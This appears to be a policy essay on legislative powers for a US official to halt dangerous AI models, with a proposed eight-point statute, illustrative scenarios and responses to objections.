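Section 8 of the July bill is much more careful than the laws officials used in 2026. The secretary must make a written finding that gives the facts and her main reasons. The order must describe the danger, set a timetable and state the conditions for lifting the order. It can cover particular users or uses instead of the whole model, so she could block one dangerous feature while hospitals keep using the rest.

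But the definitions are broader than the word "emergency" suggests. The secretary may act on an "imminent catastrophic risk", which means a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Because only the risk must be present, the bill, read literally, would let her halt a model today over a foreseeable disaster ten years away. A judge might read "imminent" more strictly, but the D.C. Circuit read the supply chain statute broadly, so it would be risky to rely on that.

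The bill also requires a technical assessment only if the secretary has published relevant methods. A secretary who publishes none can skip the assessment. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the power would not cover a dangerous system that an agency was lawfully using.

Other proposals are looser still. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan July 2026 bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems it deemed capable of causing "catastrophic harm". That standard could cover many useful systems. Congress should write the definition itself, because agencies can take years to write one. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that, four years after a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable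 "critical" incident.

### A halting power that keeps the five conditions

A better power might read as follows, in plain words. The periods are judgments, and a legislature could reasonably choose others.

1. The commerce secretary may order anyone who develops or runs an AI model to suspend or restrict it. She needs written evidence that the model is causing an incident on the scale already defined, or will probably cause one within 14 days. The order may go no further than the danger requires.
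2. The order takes effect at once and lasts at most seven days, plus any time by which the company delays the judge's review. She may not issue another on the same evidence.
3. Within 24 hours she publishes the order, her reasons and what would end it. Details that would help an attacker go into a sealed annex for the judge, the company's security-cleared lawyers and two committees of Congress. The annex opens after two years unless a judge finds that it is still dangerous.
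4. She must say whether other available models can do the same thing and, if so, why she has not restricted them.
5. The order goes to a federal judge the next day, without anyone having to sue. The judge appoints an independent expert, hears both sides and decides afresh whether the evidence is good enough. The company can demand a hearing within 48 hours.
6. If the judge confirms the order, it can last 60 days. It then lapses unless Congress passes a law to extend it, for up to six months at a time.
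7. Every three months the government publishes how many orders it issued and how many judges confirmed or rejected, even if the number is zero.
8. The government keeps its own staff to test models and check repairs. The whole power expires after three years, in the spring after a congressional election, unless Congress renews it.

Publication and the quarterly count keep the power visible, and automatic review ensures that somebody contests each order. A later majority can change the law at any time and can end an order by refusing to extend it. Public testers make a change practical because the government does not have to take the company's word that a repair works. The seven-day limit stops a mistake from lasting as long as the model's commercial life.

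The rule on extensions also reverses the effect of delay in Congress. An order ends if it never gets a vote, whereas a president's declared emergency continues if the House avoids a vote, as it did over the tariffs in 2025.

An extension aimed at one company's model could be challenged as a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit upheld a law that barred federal agencies from using software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company, because the law's purpose was to protect government networks rather than to punish. A ban on all sales would burden a company more than losing the federal government as a customer, so it could look more like punishment. Congress could reduce that risk by extending the restriction to every model with the same dangerous ability.

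### An attack at two in the morning

Suppose criminals use a company's model to take over water plants' control systems. By 2 a.m. on a Saturday, three plants have lost control of their chlorine dosing, and the model is breaking into twenty more.

The secretary orders the company to block the accounts and switch off the model's ability to operate other computers. The company complies before three. She does not need a judge, a vote or a declaration of emergency to act, so the safeguards do not delay her. On Saturday night she publishes the order and puts the technical method in the annex. The judge confirms the order on Wednesday, after the expert reproduces the attack. Twelve days later the government's testers find that the company's repair works, and the secretary lifts the restriction.

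The power is much weaker if the criminals have downloaded the model. The secretary could still order the cloud company whose computers they rent to stop running it, although the FRONTIER Act might not allow this, since section 8(d) binds the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act together with them. If the criminals own their computers, no order to an American company will help, and the water plants will have to disconnect their controls.

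### A false alarm before an election

Now suppose the head of an AI company has spent the autumn attacking the president. Three weeks before the election, the secretary halts the company's main model, citing a secret report that the model can help people poison reservoirs.

She has to explain within a day why she expects mass harm within 14 days. She also has to say whether rival models give the same answers. The judge's expert asks four of them the same questions and gets much the same answers, and the report in the annex turns out not to describe an actual plot. The judge ends the order on the sixth day. The next quarterly count shows one order issued and one rejected.

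The company has still lost nearly a week of business, and some customers will not come back. If the secretary had acted on the Friday before the vote, even a hearing within 48 hours might have come too late for a ruling before election day. No version of the power can fully prevent this, because a dishonest official can misuse any power that lets officials act within an hour. The draft limits the abuse to days and makes it public. A legislature could add personal penalties for officials who knowingly give false reasons, but penalties that are too harsh might make an honest official hesitate in an emergency.

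### Objections

Delay may lead to deaths even though the initial order takes effect immediately. A judge who has never studied AI might wrongly end a necessary order on the seventh day, or Congress might be too divided to extend one after two months. The independent expert reduces the risk in court, and the secretary can act again if she has new evidence. The risk in Congress has only a partial answer. Two months is usually enough time to repair a model that runs on its developer's servers, and a danger that lasts longer should be addressed by a general law. But a divided Congress may pass no law, and people could then die because of the safeguard. Anyone who supports the safeguard has to accept that risk and judge it smaller than the danger of letting one official halt any model indefinitely.

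A sunset clause also gives industry regular chances to weaken the law. AI companies have shown that they will spend tens of millions of dollars on elections, and every renewal would give them a reason to spend more. Legislators can limit the damage by letting only some provisions expire. The power to halt a model should expire, because the government could abuse it. Duties to test models and report incidents should stay in force unless legislators repeal them. Companies could still demand weaker testing rules in exchange for not opposing renewal of the halting power, and no statute can stop Congress from agreeing.

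Courts usually favour rich companies, partly because a company that can afford to litigate for years can keep doing what it likes in the meantime. Under this draft, any delay the company causes is added to the seven days, so it gains nothing by dragging out the review. Automatic review also helps small developers that could not afford to sue, and the government could pay the legal costs of any company that wins. People harmed by a model would still have less help than its developer, but the judge could accept written evidence from them, as well as from customers and researchers.

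The hardest objection comes from people who want some rules to be difficult to undo. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that it would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department for AI. Supporters can argue that a ban protects reversibility, because a later majority could repeal it but could not vote away a system that people had built and could not control.

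That argument supports having a ban, but its supporters may also want to make repeal hard, because a single Congress that gave in to pressure could end the ban. Suppose each new Congress has a 10 percent chance of repealing it. The chance that the ban survives ten Congresses, or twenty years, is 0.9 to the tenth power, about 35 percent. If some obstacle cut the chance of repeal to 3 percent per Congress, the ban would have about a 74 percent chance of lasting that long.

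But no statute can bind a later Congress, so a ban that was hard to repeal would need a constitutional amendment. It would be a mistake to put the definition of a banned system in that amendment, because nobody knows exactly which systems would be uncontrollable. A definition written in 2026 might miss a dangerous system in 2036, or forbid a harmless medical system that would have saved lives, and a later repeal could not bring back the people who died without it. If voters decided to entrench anything, it should be a short rule against building systems that people cannot shut down, with the technical definition left to ordinary law. A later majority could still change the definition so that the rule had no effect, but it would have to do so in public.
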